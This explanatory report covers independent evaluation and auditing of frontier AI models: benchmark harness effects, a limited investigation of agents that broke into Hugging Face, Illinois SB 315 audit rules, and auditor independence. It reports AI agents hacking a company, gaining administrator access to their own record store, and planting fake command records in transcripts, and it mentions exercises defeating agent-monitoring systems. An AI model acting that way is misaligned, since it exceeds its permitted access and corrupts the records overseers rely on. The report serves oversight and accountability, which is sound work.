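### How the test setup changed Astra's score

Even an independent test result can mislead people if the claim leaves out how the test was set up. ARC Prize, a foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out. A program called a *harness* presents each game to the AI model and carries out its moves. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

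With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra could use two features that OpenAI designed for it. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other condenses long conversations. Scores varied with the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

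| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the other. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

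Both scores are accurate, but they suit different decisions. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions. A customer who will use OpenAI's features learns more from the Provider Adapter score. OpenAI's complaint was reasonable, because a neutral setup can understate the performance its customers get. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this argument about GPT-5.6 Sol.

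TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. The comparison was misleading because the scores came from different setups. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement but a smaller one than the comparison suggested.

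OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which the quotation doesn't mention. ARC Prize has since committed to reporting both kinds of score with clear labels. ARC Prize can confirm how well Astra played, but it still can't see the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it can't confirm what the model carried over from one request to the next.

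### Six days with the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two employees of the AI safety organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another such organisation, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and limits of this work in unusual detail.

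The three researchers agreed with OpenAI on seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July. These included which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned remedies would be effective. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had said that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.

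They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, with the original reasoning traces. They also received the contents of a message board the agents had used, more than 70,000 messages and files in total. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for whatever else they needed. They couldn't run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

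The way OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered a great deal. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 that matched keywords connected with the break-in. This search was likely to miss agents that used the message board without taking part in the attack. After the researchers pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. To test this larger set, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because some transcripts had gaps, the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of that activity.

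Someone could also have altered the evidence before the researchers saw it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that this materially changed the records, but they can't rule it out. As experiments, agents had also planted fake records of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes the researchers found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones could have escaped notice.

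Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 238 words a minute would need about 68,000 hours, or 34 years of full-time work, to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore relied on AI agents for much of the reading. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them.

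OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' traces, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the researchers paraphrased others. In return, the researchers could state whether the redactions mattered. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise.

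A commenter on the forum LessWrong called the terms of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The criticism is fair regarding OpenAI's control over the text, but publishing the limits lets readers judge how far to rely on the findings.

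### What the law requires

OpenAI gave these researchers access voluntarily. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, under Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties on such developers, but not annual audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with parts of the EU's AI Act, under which developers mostly assess and report their own risks.

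According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

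LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on how results are reported, kept and published. A summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor, says that the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer and that a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Between audits, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

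The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The audit therefore won't show whether a model's answers are accurate. A developer that promises less in its framework may also find it easier to comply.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check legal compliance when the developer's documents are not enough to establish it. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to independent external evaluations, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by the end of 2025.

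### Who pays and who chooses

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor. An auditor who owns no shares in the developer may still want the contract renewed. Formal independence is not enough, since professional auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed.

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%, which is hard when so few companies develop frontier models. The researchers who proposed the assurance levels suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead of the developer being audited. Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when an audit understates a risk. There is little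 evidence so far on which arrangement works best.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it examines, but it does need their cooperation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because a developer could no longer respond to a critical report by refusing further access.

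### Access, staff and secrecy

An audit with limited access is weaker but can still be useful. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities in systems that no customer could have tested. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor can report the refusal and count it against the claim, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds records.

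Qualified auditors are scarce. The paper that proposed the assurance levels estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing. The paper proposes barring experts from leading an audit of a company whose shares they own, but allowing them to contribute specialist work if they disclose the holding. According to the paper, there could soon be enough auditors for the two lower levels, but not enough to audit every developer at the highest ones. A law requiring more audits than qualified people could carry out would encourage superficial work.

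Cost is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. The researchers roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. A $600,000 audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.12% of that revenue, but a start-up might have to delay or abandon a product to pay for it.

Developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, because model weights are valuable and details of a weakness can help attackers. Attackers may also target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises.

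For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. This protects the auditor's conclusions better than letting the developer approve the whole text, but readers may still be unable to see the evidence for a conclusion. They then have to trust the auditor, or a regulator who has read the full version.

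### What a pass means

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 acting against its developer's intentions was "very low but not negligible". It also considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss both reservations. An audit report should therefore state, alongside its conclusion, which version of the model was audited, what period the audit covered, what access the auditor had and what was excluded.

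How much a pass should raise confidence in a claim also depends on why the claim might be false. Suppose an AAL-1 auditor passes 95% of true claims, 30% of claims that are false through carelessness, and 95% of claims that are false because the company concealed something. A pass then multiplies the odds that the claim is true rather than carelessly false by about 3.2 (0.95/0.30), but doesn't change the odds that it is true rather than deceptive (0.95/0.95). A second AAL-1 audit that would miss the same concealment wouldn't help a customer who mainly fears deception. That customer would need an auditor with enough access to find what the company might hide.
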